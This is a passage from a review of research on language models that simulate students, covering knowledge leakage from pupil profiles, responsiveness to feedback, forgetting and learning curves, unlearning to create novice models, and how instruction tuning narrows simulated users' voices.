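The researchers analysed 130 conversations between human teachers and these simulated pupils, containing 3,339 pupil replies. Human annotators had marked 488 violations of the profiles. Four language models then classified the violations, and the researchers decided the cases where fewer than three models agreed.

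| Scenario | Violations | Knowledge leakage | Metacognition leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecilia, addition | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Raphael, subtraction | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Caleb, science | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The percentages in the table show only how the violations divide by type. They do not show how often the simulators fail. Xu and colleagues chose the 130 conversations because each contained at least one violation, so dividing 488 by 3,339 does not mean that simulated pupils break their profiles in 15% of replies.

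They show that Raphael and Caleb mostly went wrong by being too clever. The two forms of leakage account for at most 44% of Cecilia's violations, so most of hers were of another kind. This difference could come from the model as well as the task, because GPT-4o played Cecilia and the newer GPT-5.3-chat played the other two. A simulated pupil can also fail to do something its profile says it can do. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know, although his faulty method gives a definite answer, 150.

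Metacognition leakage was less common in all three scenarios, but this does not mean that it is easier for models to avoid. Xu and colleagues point out that they did not control how often teachers asked questions that invited it. A simulated pupil has fewer chances to recognise its mistake if the teacher mostly asks for answers to sums.

### Replaying the same question

To find out how much the conversation contributes to leakage, the researchers took cases in which Raphael or Caleb had known too much and put the same teacher's question to five model configurations. Each configuration included the pupil's profile, but they differed in how much of the earlier conversation the model received and in what form. The table gives the share of new replies that again violated the profile for GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both pupils.

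| What came before the teacher's question | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with the question reworded if necessary | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The original conversation, included in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, presented as the model's own dialogue | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with fresh replies from the model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

A single question produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations, for both pupils. Testing a simulated student with isolated questions will therefore probably overestimate how well it keeps to its profile in a lesson. Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation places competing demands on the model, which has to preserve the misconception while responding helpfully to a teacher who keeps trying to correct it.

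The fourth condition suggests another possible cause. In the second and third, the model continued a conversation that already contained the original pupil's replies. Some of those replies may have shown too much understanding, which would make the model more likely to do the same. In the fourth, GPT-5.3-chat wrote all the replies itself and violated Raphael's profile in 70% of cases instead of about 90%. Earlier mistakes in the transcript may therefore explain part of the effect of conversation, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because 70% is still higher than the 61.7% for a single question.

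The researchers replayed only questions that had already caused a violation, so 90% is the rate on questions known to be difficult for this model. Small differences between conditions deserve little weight because the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 questions for Raphael and 17 for Caleb, each replayed three times. The researchers also checked about 200 replies on which at least three of the four judging models agreed, and they agreed with the majority on only 81%.

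### More reasoning does not help much

A reasoning model could in principle use its extra reasoning to check its answer against the student's profile. But it could also use that reasoning to find the correct answer, as OpenAI's o1 did when it played a weak student and corrected its own mistakes.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with reasoning effort set to none and to high. High effort led to slightly fewer violations when the model received only a single question, but to more violations in all three conditions with a conversation. If the extra reasoning mainly helped the model follow its instructions, it should have reduced violations in the conversations too. A longer conversation may give the model more to work out about the problem and what the teacher wants to hear, but the experiment does not show what the model used its reasoning for.

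Do and colleagues also report that reasoning makes simulated students less selective, but their evidence, a comparison of two versions of Qwen3 80B, is very weak. The Thinking version flipped one or two percentage points more often in most conditions, but the ordinary version already flipped in at least 92% of cases, which left little room for an increase. Both versions had an SFS of 0.01, rounded to two decimal places, on both collections with both prompts.

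*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested a parallel case in fiction by having seven models play characters ranging from heroes to villains, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning did not reliably improve the portrayal of villains and sometimes made it slightly worse. Across these experiments, extra reasoning is not a remedy, but whether it does harm is uncertain because the measured differences are small.

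### Are stronger models better or worse at this?

Do and colleagues find that more capable models are less selective about feedback. Xu and colleagues find that more capable models generally leak less competence. Someone choosing a model for a simulated student would therefore pick a less capable one based on the first paper and a more capable one based on the second.

For the first finding, Do and colleagues used an unusual measure of capability, F_G, which is the share of problems that a model gets right after being told only to try again. They found a strong negative correlation between F_G and the SFS. But some of that correlation comes from how the SFS is calculated, because the formula subtracts F_G. If two models have the same F_T and F_M, the one with the higher F_G has the lower SFS.

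The scores show no such pattern by model size. Qwen3 4B is the smallest of the seven models and has one of the lowest scores, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama does only about as well as the 8-billion one. The clearest division is between the two Llama models and the other five.

The explanation is still plausible. A model can only flip to the correct answer if it can solve the problem, and Qwen3 4B is small but evidently good at these problems. Llama 3.1 8B still gave a wrong answer or no clear one in 41% of Malrule cases after being told to try again. It may have stayed in character, or it may have tried to solve the problem and failed, so a low flip rate in a weak model is poor evidence that it can hold a misconception.

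The second finding also has a weakness, because the replayed questions were ones that GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage in any comparison. The test excluded questions that GPT-5.3-chat handled well but GPT-5.5 would have failed. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and older models such as GPT-4o is fairer, since neither had produced the failures that the researchers selected.

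The two findings could both be right, because the models faced different tasks. Do and colleagues gave the model a wrong answer and left it to guess the belief behind it. With no other guidance, a model that is better at maths will find the right answer more often. Xu and colleagues described the misconception in detail, with examples of what the pupil would say. The arithmetic was also easy enough that any of their models could probably do it, so the models more likely differed in how well they followed a long list of instructions, which stronger models are generally better at too.

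The two studies also define success differently. Raphael should keep his method however well the teacher explains borrowing, while the students in Do and colleagues' experiment should give up theirs after a good explanation. A simulator that never learned anything would therefore play Raphael very well but have an SFS of zero.

A more capable model is probably better both at solving the problem and at following a description of someone who can't. Which effect is stronger may depend largely on how much the model has been told. An experiment could test this by giving weak and strong models the same full profile and then all three kinds of feedback.

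In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) gave one model, Qwen2.5 32B, a record of each skill that its simulated student had mastered, lacked or misunderstood. After each piece of feedback, the model updated the record where needed, then wrote the student's reply from it. In 40 test cases, the record always changed after relevant feedback and never changed after a request to try again, irrelevant information, feedback about another skill or the answer alone.

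The instructions for updating the record told the model to ignore exactly these kinds of unhelpful feedback, which may explain the apparently perfect selectivity. The test also counted changes in the record, whereas the SFS counts changes in the student's answers. In a separate check of replies during tutoring, another language model rated only 61% as fully consistent with the assigned gaps and misconceptions. The test still shows that a model can recognise which feedback ought to matter when it is given the student's beliefs and asked to decide. In their longer prompt, Do and colleagues asked the student to consider whether the feedback was relevant, but did not tell the model what the student believed. They later raised the SFS considerably by training two of the smaller models further.

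### What real pupils do after feedback

Under the SFS, a student counts as realistic if targeted feedback nearly always works and the other two kinds nearly always fail. This assumes that children respond that way, but Do and colleagues did not try the three kinds of feedback on real pupils. Nobody knows what score a class of real pupils would get, though it would almost certainly be lower than 1.

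Real misconceptions are less stable than the ones in the experiment. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) describes pupils who switched between subtraction bugs in the middle of a test, and others who kept the same bug for months. In one study, 49% of third-graders, 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders had stable bugs. Some of this decline reflects older pupils learning the correct method. But only 19% of the third-graders were free of bugs, which leaves about a third whose errors followed no stable rule.

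VanLehn reproduces the test of a pupil who did not know which column to borrow from in longer problems. The pupil handled this in three different ways during the test, one of which was correct. If a teacher had only told this pupil to try again, the second answer could easily have been right. Real pupils also make slips, which they can often correct without explanation.

Some classroom evidence shows that a diagnosis helps, though the effect is much less clear than the SFS assumes. Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, divided a class of nine-year-olds into two matched groups, who practised subtraction on a computer for two half-hour sessions. When a child in one group made a mistake, the program showed a short message about the likely cause. The other group saw "Bad luck, please try again". Both groups could get an explanation of the correct method, which normally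 appeared after three errors on a problem.

Both groups improved on a later written test. The children who had received a diagnosis got rid of significantly more of their bugs. Their overall scores also rose more, but not by a statistically significant margin. Nicolson stresses that a few children who had started badly accounted for most of the difference between the groups. He suggests that for more advanced children, whose errors are often slips, hearing that something is wrong may be enough.

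Nicolson also describes earlier studies by Sleeman and colleagues (1989), in which some human tutors explained to high-school algebra students why their particular errors were wrong, while others ignored the errors and taught the correct method again. Both approaches worked equally well, and better than no help. The three kinds of feedback in the SFS don't include reteaching the method without mentioning the error, although this is a very common way to teach. A realistic student might well abandon a misconception because a teacher clearly demonstrated the right method, even if the teacher never identified the wrong one.

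*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a trial on the Eedi platform with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. After getting a multiple-choice question wrong, some pupils received a prewritten hint about their specific mistake and then tried the same question again. They got it right 65.4% of the time. After a live chat with a human tutor, pupils were right 91.2% of the time. A pupil guessing among the three remaining answers would be right 33.3% of the time.

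The prewritten hint roughly corresponds to targeted feedback, so a realistic F_T for a short hint may be closer to 0.65 than to 1. The trial had no equivalent of misaligned or generic feedback. If pupils did no better than chance after either, their SFS would be about 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32. Pupils who had only made a slip would do better than chance, which would lower the score further. A simulated student with an SFS of 0.9 could therefore be less realistic than one with 0.3.

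This makes the ideal less certain, but it only slightly weakens the criticism of the models. On the Eedi questions, GPT-OSS 120B found the correct answer 97% of the time after being told only that its first answer was wrong. Pupils in the trial, who worked on different questions, found the correct answer 65.4% of the time even with a hint about their own mistake. The model's behaviour would be realistic only if real pupils were remarkably good at correcting themselves without help.

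## Forgetting and learning over time

A pupil who learns to borrow in subtraction on Monday may be unable to do it two weeks later. Such forgetting hardly matters in a simulation of one lesson. But testing a revision schedule or a term-long course on simulated students requires them to forget between lessons, and to improve with practice about as fast as real pupils do.

### Three meanings of forgetting

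People forget gradually, and they usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured both effects in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables.

A language model can lose track of a long conversation, but this is different from forgetting over time. For every reply, it rereads the conversation, up to a maximum length called the context window. It can overlook details inside that window and has no access to anything outside it. The number of days between messages makes no difference. If a teacher stops on Monday and continues two weeks later, the simulated pupil still has Monday's whole lesson in its context window. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder--Decoder LLMs* (2026), which tests ways of adding memory to a model, accordingly plots recall against the number of conversation turns since a fact appeared.

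Machine unlearning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to suppress selected knowledge. The model loses this knowledge when a developer runs the training, and the knowledge does not keep fading afterward.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tomlin and colleagues gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Direct comparisons like this make it hard to accept, for current models, the description in *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) of a memory that decays exponentially, much like a person's.

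Models that do lose knowledge may give wrong answers where a person would often say they had forgotten. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes an AI agent that stores facts in its weights and loses many of the older ones. From the newest facts to the oldest, its correct answers fell from 60% to 33% and its wrong answers rose from 33% to 52%, while the share of questions it left unanswered rose only from 7% to 16%.

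### Drawing each memory from a curve

A simple forgetting curve gives the probability p that a pupil still recalls a skill t days after last practising it:

p = exp(−t/S)

S stands for the strength of the memory, in days. If S is 5, the pupil recalls the skill with probability exp(−2/5) = 0.67 after two days and exp(−10/5) = 0.14 after ten. In a class of 30 such pupils, about 20 could still borrow after two days and about 4 after ten. Doubling S slows the decline considerably:

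| Days since practice | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall with S = 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Recall with S = 10 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

A small program outside the language model can apply this curve. At the start of each lesson, it calculates p and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each skill. If the number for borrowing is below p, the program prompts the model to play a pupil who remembers how to borrow. Otherwise, it prompts the model to play a pupil who has forgotten, and describes what the pupil does instead. It should keep the result for the whole lesson, or the pupil could remember borrowing in one problem and forget it in the next. After successful practice, the program resets t to zero and increases S, so the next decline is slower. It also has to record that the pupil once knew the skill, so that a short reminder can restore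 it.

The formula simplifies how people forget. With S = 5, the pupil loses 18% of the remaining probability every day, whereas real forgetting tends to slow down over time. *FadeMem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, adds an exponent that speeds up or slows down the decline, and strengthens a memory each time the agent uses it. In *Towards LLM-Empowered Knowledge Tracing via LLM-Student Hierarchical Behavior Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* (2026), a simulated student forgets difficult material faster. However, a more flexible formula makes a simulation realistic only if the formula's numbers come from real pupils.

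The model also has to follow the result of the draw and not reveal knowledge the pupil is supposed to have forgotten. In *The Imperfect Learner*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) told models playing an elementary school pupil that the pupil had learned seven science concepts but did not know an eighth. The researchers then asked about the eighth, sometimes with trick questions. Qwen3 8B revealed knowledge of it in 51% of its replies, Gemma 2 9B in 23% and two GPT models in about 11%. If these rates also applied to borrowing, a pupil who should remember it 14% of the time after ten days would appear to remember it about 23% of the time with a GPT model and 58% with Qwen.

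### Asking a model to be forgetful

A simpler approach is to tell the model that people have limited memories and let it decide what to forget. Wang and colleagues tried this with two prompts. One told the models to imitate a person in a psychology experiment, and the other also reminded them that people forget and make mistakes. The first prompt did not change any model's digit span. The second helped a few models, but on most tasks neither prompt brought scores much closer to human ones. The clearest exception was retelling a short story, where many models became more like people.

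Examples helped more. Giving GPT-5.4 the full results of five people on the same task brought its scores closer to human scores. Results from a different memory task barely helped, so the examples did not teach it how human memory works in general.

The researchers then had each model read the material, save notes in a store with only four entries, and answer from the notes alone. They chose four because psychologists often put the capacity of human working memory at about four chunks. This limit brought scores closer to human ones on most tasks, particularly the digit and word tasks. But it made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6's scores on questions about a Wikipedia passage, perhaps because a capable model can fit a lot into four written notes.

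Even when the models' scores were closer to people's, their mistakes were different. When people got a sequence of digits wrong, 55% of their answers had the right length, compared with 87% for models that had only the reminder about limited memory. The percentage was higher for these models because they often repeated the entire sequence and changed one or two digits in the middle. Models with the four-entry store often left off the end instead.

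Wang and colleagues also tested whether a more forgetful model could predict which texts people would remember. They wrote four versions of each of ten fictional biographies, some with repeated facts and some with distracting details. Each of 100 people read one text and answered questions from memory. The best model, Llama 3 8B with the four-entry store, picked the text that people remembered better in about 65% of pairs, versus 50% for guessing. The improvement was not consistent across models. In all of these experiments, people answered within a single session, so the results do not show how well a simulated student would imitate forgetting over days or weeks.

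### Simulators with built-in forgetting

Some simulators do include an explicit rule for longer-term forgetting. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues describe one of them, Agent4Edu, as ensuring that recall "decays realistically over time". The rule itself gives little reason to think so. In Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent4Edu*, the simulated student forgets an exercise record when this function exceeds 0.99:

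g = 1 / (1 + e^−(n − i))

Here n is the current practice step and i is the step at which the student did the exercise. The value of g is 0.982 after four steps and 0.993 after five, so the student keeps every record for four steps and loses it at the fifth, no matter how much time the steps take. The simulator also has a short-term memory that holds the last five records. Taken literally, these settings mean that a record leaves both memories at the same time, and only summaries and estimates of the student's proficiency last longer.

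Gao and colleagues tested Agent4Edu on 18,045 answers from 500 Chinese high-school students in mathematics and physics. It predicted whether students would answer later exercises correctly with 66.7% accuracy, about one percentage point better than the best older method. Its F1 score, a measure of how well it identified correct answers, was 79.8%. Together, these figures imply that it correctly predicted a wrong answer in less than 1% of test cases. It must have predicted success nearly every time, which is a poor way to simulate students who forget. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the forgetting rule, but this shows only that the rule helped with prediction. Their data included the time of each answer, so they could have checked whether students and simulations both did worse after long breaks, but they report no such test.

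*The Imperfect Learner* describes a simulator, SimLearner, that gives each science concept a mastery score. At each learning episode, it multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds credit for any understanding the pupil has shown. Without new credit, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.48 after ten episodes. Simulated pupils with this memory system stayed at 77% to 92% of the level set by American curriculum standards through grades 1 to 5, while those without it reached 179% in first grade. These standards describe what pupils should know by the end of a grade, and many real pupils will have forgotten some of it.

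In *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a 12-month course in English grammar without any memory decay. The simulated learners' long-term memory stores summaries, past exam answers and reflections, and the program retrieves the relevant ones before each exam. Monthly scores rose over the year, with large swings, as they might for a pupil who could consult perfect notes during every exam.

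None of these three teams compared its simulated students with real pupils who had retaken the same test after a delay. A proper check would involve teaching a class a skill, testing some pupils after two days and others after ten, and counting how many practice problems each needed to relearn it. The simulated class would have to match both how much the real pupils forgot and how quickly they relearned.

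### How real pupils improve

Researchers have much better data on improvement with practice. Errors usually fall quickly at first and then more slowly, a pattern known as the power law of practice:

E(n) = A · n^(−α)

E(n) is the error rate at the nth opportunity to practise a skill, A is the error rate at the first, and α sets the speed of improvement. If A is 0.60 and α is 0.5, pupils make errors 60% of the time at the first opportunity, 30% at the fourth and 15% at the sixteenth. The error rate halves after three more opportunities, then takes another twelve to halve again.

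The curve appears only if researchers follow one skill at a time. In *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (2026), errors in students' programs declined roughly as the power law predicts when the researchers marked each skill separately. The law largely failed to fit when they marked each whole program right or wrong, because a student can use several skills correctly in a program that doesn't work.

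Students also learn at more similar speeds than one might expect. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) summarises earlier research on 1.3 million interactions with teaching software. Students started with different amounts of knowledge but improved at a very similar rate with each practice opportunity, and needed about seven opportunities on average to reach 80% mastery. A realistic simulated class should therefore vary more in its students' starting knowledge than in how fast they learn.

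Bayesian knowledge tracing follows a single pupil instead of an average and revises the probability of mastery after every answer. Suppose this probability is 0.40, a pupil with the skill slips 10% of the time, and a pupil without it guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability of mastery becomes:

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

The method then accounts for the chance that the pupil learned something from the attempt. If that chance is 20%, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. After a wrong answer, the same two steps would have lowered it from 0.40 to 0.26.

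A simulator can also use knowledge tracing to decide what its student knows. In *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), an outside program uses it to limit which concepts a simulated programming student may apply. The standard version assumes that a pupil never loses a skill after mastering it, so a simulated student could fit this version perfectly without ever forgetting anything.

### Language models on a learning curve

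In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) connected language models to tutoring programs that real students had used. Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o worked through problems in 30 topics, filling in one step at a time. The tutoring program marked each step, and the researchers added each marked step to the model's prompt as an example to consult. When the prompt reached 50,000 characters, they deleted the oldest examples.

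Weitekamp and colleagues compared the models' errors on first attempts with those of 192 human learners, over about three to ten problems per topic. They describe the error curves, averaged over all the skills, as "qualitatively quite similar", but give no statistic for how closely they match. An average over 30 topics could also hide large differences, for example if a model made few errors on topics that people found hard.

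Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that the models were learning mathematics. The models had already been trained on more maths problems than a person solves in a lifetime, and their weights did not change during practice. The researchers suspect that the examples mainly showed the models where to enter each answer and in what order. This is quite plausible, and they could test it by first letting the models practise with the software on unrelated problems. If the early errors then disappeared, the improvement in the original learning curve would have come from the models getting used to the software.

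The prompt resembled one that asks for the correct next step, so these were real errors, not role-play. *CogEvolution* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to play students and compared them with 1,245 eighth-graders over six months. Over 100 practice opportunities, the students' errors fell steeply and then levelled off, while the prompted models' error curves stayed nearly flat. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human curve, Llama 3 70B scored 0.45, GPT-4o 0.52 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.61. A language model combined with Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.78. The paper's own system, which revises a record of the student's knowledge after each exercise, scored 0.92.

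The order of these results is believable, since there is little reason to expect a model with no record of its progress to improve. The exact values are harder to trust, because Zhang and colleagues describe the measure in one place as the fit to a power law and in another as the match with the students' own curve. Under the second definition, a completely flat line scores at most zero. A curve with the right average and shape would need about a quarter of the students' improvement to score 0.45, which is more than "nearly flat" suggests.

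In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied single replies in real online maths tutoring rather than a whole course. They gave a model a conversation up to some point and had it write the student's next reply. A knowledge-tracing model then estimated how much this reply and the real student's reply each changed the student's apparent mastery. They sorted the changes by size into five groups with equal numbers in each, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the change from the model's reply matched the change from the real one.

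Prompted models scored between 0.81 and 0.84, and models trained further on student dialogues scored about 0.87 or 0.88. For comparison, always choosing the middle size would give about 0.70. Some agreement is also likely because the real and simulated replies share the same earlier conversation. Prompted models did somewhat worse than trained ones on this test, but a model could do well on single replies and still learn much too fast over a whole lesson.

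### Removing knowledge from the model

These methods all leave the model's own knowledge in place. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) tried to suppress that knowledge. They wanted a simulated beginner whom real students could teach, so they aimed for a knowledge gap rather than gradual forgetting.

They used Mistral 7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python, some from websites and some written by ChatGPT. They tried to make the model forget the 16 topics with the most questions and retain six others. For the unlearning, they used between 10% and 50% of the questions on the 16 topics. They replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model towards those, while also training it to keep its performance on the material it was supposed to retain.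 They tested it on other questions about the 16 topics, so a lower score would mean the loss had spread beyond the questions used in training.

The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% after the mildest unlearning and below 50% at the 40% unlearning level and above. Developers can therefore choose roughly how weak the student should be, which they have rarely been able to do with prompts. But the paper gives no separate score for the six retained topics, so it is unclear how selective the loss was.

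The method may also produce something closer to misconceptions than to gaps in knowledge, because training a model towards plausible wrong answers teaches it to prefer them. In one example, the model had to explain the Python instruction that links a new error to the original one. It replied confidently that the instruction hides the original error for security reasons. A beginner who had never seen the instruction might guess this too, but would probably sound less certain.

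Song and colleagues state in their abstract that unlearning produced more novice-like answers than prompting alone, but their experiments do not show this. They compared the unlearned model only with the original model, which they had not asked to play a beginner, and they leave the comparison with prompting to future work. They also did not compare it with real beginners, so a score below 50% shows that the model is weak, but not that it is weak in the way students are.

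They then tried to restore the knowledge in two ways. One was to retrain the model on the questions and correct answers they had used for unlearning. The other was a teaching dialogue in which the weakened model answered a question and explained its choice, another model judged the answer, and a third, DeepSeek-V3.2, explained what was wrong. The researchers trained the weakened model on these explanations and had it retry the question. After this teaching, the model in the example correctly said that the instruction keeps the two errors linked, which helps with debugging.

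Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, and the dialogues generally restored more, especially after mild unlearning. Neither brought the model back to 85%, and the remaining gap was larger after stronger unlearning. The paper graphs the recovery but gives no exact figures. On the topic of exception handling, the mildly weakened model began to improve within a few rounds, while more heavily weakened ones gave only occasional correct answers for a long time.

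In one respect this is more like learning than what happened in TutorGym, because the change remains in the model's weights after the conversation ends. But the model improved because the researchers trained it further between attempts, not because it learned from the conversation as a pupil would. When it correctly answered a question that had just been explained to it, it could have simply memorised the answer. Its better scores on separate test questions are stronger evidence of learning, though the training may also have uncovered knowledge that was still in the model.

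People who relearn something also recover old knowledge, so that explanation alone would not make the recovery unrealistic. To test whether it resembles human relearning, the researchers would need to give the same lessons to a similar model that had never learned the 16 topics. If it does, the unlearned model should learn faster than the model that never knew the topics, and the difference should be about as large as it is between people who have forgotten Python and people who never knew it.

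## How far instruction tuning is to blame

The simulated students described so far mostly knew too much, gave up their mistakes too easily and did not forget as people do. Several research teams trace failures like these to the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their argument has four steps:

1. Assistant training rewards answers that are correct, clear and cooperative.
2. A base model can write like many different people, and this training narrows it to one voice, that of a helpful expert.
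3. The voice persists when a prompt tells the model to play someone else.
4. A model playing a student therefore seldom hesitates, makes mistakes or resists the teacher.

The opening claim describes what developers are trying to achieve, and few people would dispute it. Researchers can test much of the rest by comparing a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it. The results largely support the argument's explanation of how simulated students talk. It is much less clear whether the argument also explains why they can't keep a misconception, because hardly anyone has compared the two kinds of model on students' errors.

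### From many voices to one

A base model learns from text by a huge number of people, so what it writes depends on who seems to be speaking. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe such a model as a mixture of people. In their formula, c is the conversation so far, u is the next remark, and z is the state of the speaker, including beliefs, goals and mood:

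p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz

In effect, the model samples a speaker who fits the conversation, then a remark that fits the speaker. Many speakers fit a short conversation, so the possible remarks vary widely. Kang and colleagues argue that after assistant training, the speaker's personality no longer depends much on the conversation, because developers want the same voice every time.

The researchers tested this on seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The conversations came from Reddit, from two collections of people's chats with AI assistants, and from two collections in which people booked restaurants or planned trips with a partner. Each model wrote eight versions of what the human said next. The base models continued the transcript, while the researchers told the instruction-tuned models to continue the conversation as the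 user.

One of their measures was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the text has T tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave the i-th token the probability pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text. If a model has learned how people talk, its perplexity on human remarks should be about the same as on its own.

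The other main measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of remarks. It groups human and model remarks by similarity and checks whether the same groups are common in both collections. A model scores lower if it misses kinds of remark that people make or produces kinds that people rarely make. A score of 1 means the two collections are statistically indistinguishable.

These are the results on Reddit for six of the pairs. "Tuned" includes the two Qwen3 models, which are reasoning models.

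| Model | Perplexity of human remarks, base | Same, tuned | Perplexity of own remarks, base | Same, tuned | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 36.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
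| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 129.9 | 23.3 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

In every pair of base and tuned models, tuning made the model worse at predicting what people said and made its own remarks much more predictable. When the tuned Qwen2.5 14B predicted the next token of its own remarks, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, compared with 32 for human remarks. The eight versions of a remark also became more alike. By one estimate of how many distinct remarks a set contains, the eight from the base version of Qwen3 14B counted as 6.3, and the eight from the reasoning version as 3.3.

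This is good evidence that instruction tuning narrows the range of voices, but how much it narrows varies widely. Mistral's MAUVE score fell only from 0.97 to 0.90, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how a developer does the tuning. The prompts may also explain part of the gap, because they gave the instruction-tuned models only a few sentences of instruction and did not ask them to write briefly or casually.

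Tuning can also affect how much a simulated person reveals. In one trip-planning conversation, the traveller had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of Covid. The partner began by asking how the traveller was. The human traveller and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the partner. The instruction-tuned model said it was doing well and immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per remark, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this difference arose because the tuned models copied the wording of the list, which made their wishes easier to count.

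A simulated pupil that used its profile in this way would state its misconception before the trainee teacher had asked a question, so the trainee could not practise diagnosing it.

Kang and colleagues labelled what each remark in the booking conversations did, such as requesting something or thanking the partner, and compared the order of these acts with the order in human conversations. The advantage of base models was less consistent on this measure. For sequences of three turns, the distance from the human pattern (0 is a perfect match) was 0.33 for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 0.39 for the reasoning version. The difference was small for Mistral and almost zero for Qwen2.5 14B.

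### Writing with one model and choosing with another

Base models sometimes write something that doesn't belong in the conversation, or lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore propose tandem models, in which a base model writes several candidate remarks and an instruction-tuned model picks one. The instruction-tuned model is not allowed to change the wording, so its own style cannot get into the remark.

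In the booking conversations, the tandem came closer to the human order of acts than any of the larger models did alone, with a distance of 0.28 for three turns. On Reddit, two tandems in which base models wrote the candidates had MAUVE scores of 0.92 and 0.93. The score was only 0.73 when a tuned model both wrote the candidates and chose among them, so selection evidently can't restore variety that the candidates lack.

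Kang and colleagues say that tandem models achieved the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. On Reddit, however, the plain base models scored slightly higher than the tandems on both MAUVE and variety. The second model helps by keeping the conversation on course, but it makes the conversation slightly less realistic.

### The assistant under the costume

Instruction-tuned models seem to keep the assistant's style even when a longer prompt tells them how to write like a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told models playing users to reveal their request gradually, avoid being wordy and make an occasional typo. They then ran 2,000 opening messages from each model through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram rated real people's messages as 90% likely to be human on average, while no prompted model averaged above about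 3%. Detectors like this mainly pick up the style of assistants, so the low scores are fairly direct evidence that the models kept it.

Another of their tests is closer to the problem of simulated students. A simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer couldn't help. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to supply the answer in 61% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 20%. This closely resembles competence leakage, although no profile described what the user knew.

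Naous and colleagues also tested whether simulated users would keep to their original question when the assistant could not answer it and suggested another topic. As the user, GPT-4o kept to its question 71% of the time and GPT-4o mini did so 89% of the time.

They conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their results are more mixed. They used six measures, including how varied the opening messages were and whether the simulated user ended the conversation when the real one had. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three of them and worse on the other three. The same is true of the larger of two Llama models compared with the smaller, though some of the margins are tiny. GPT-4o did worst on not supplying answers and on sticking to its purpose, which matter most for a simulated student. Still, stronger assistants aren't always worse simulators. When Xu and colleagues gave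 models a full profile of a pupil, more capable models generally leaked less.

Naous and colleagues then trained a model to write the human side of a conversation, using about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Their larger version, UserLM-8b, started from a Llama base model with eight billion parameters. It scored 80% on the human-likeness test and avoided answering its own question 94% of the time.

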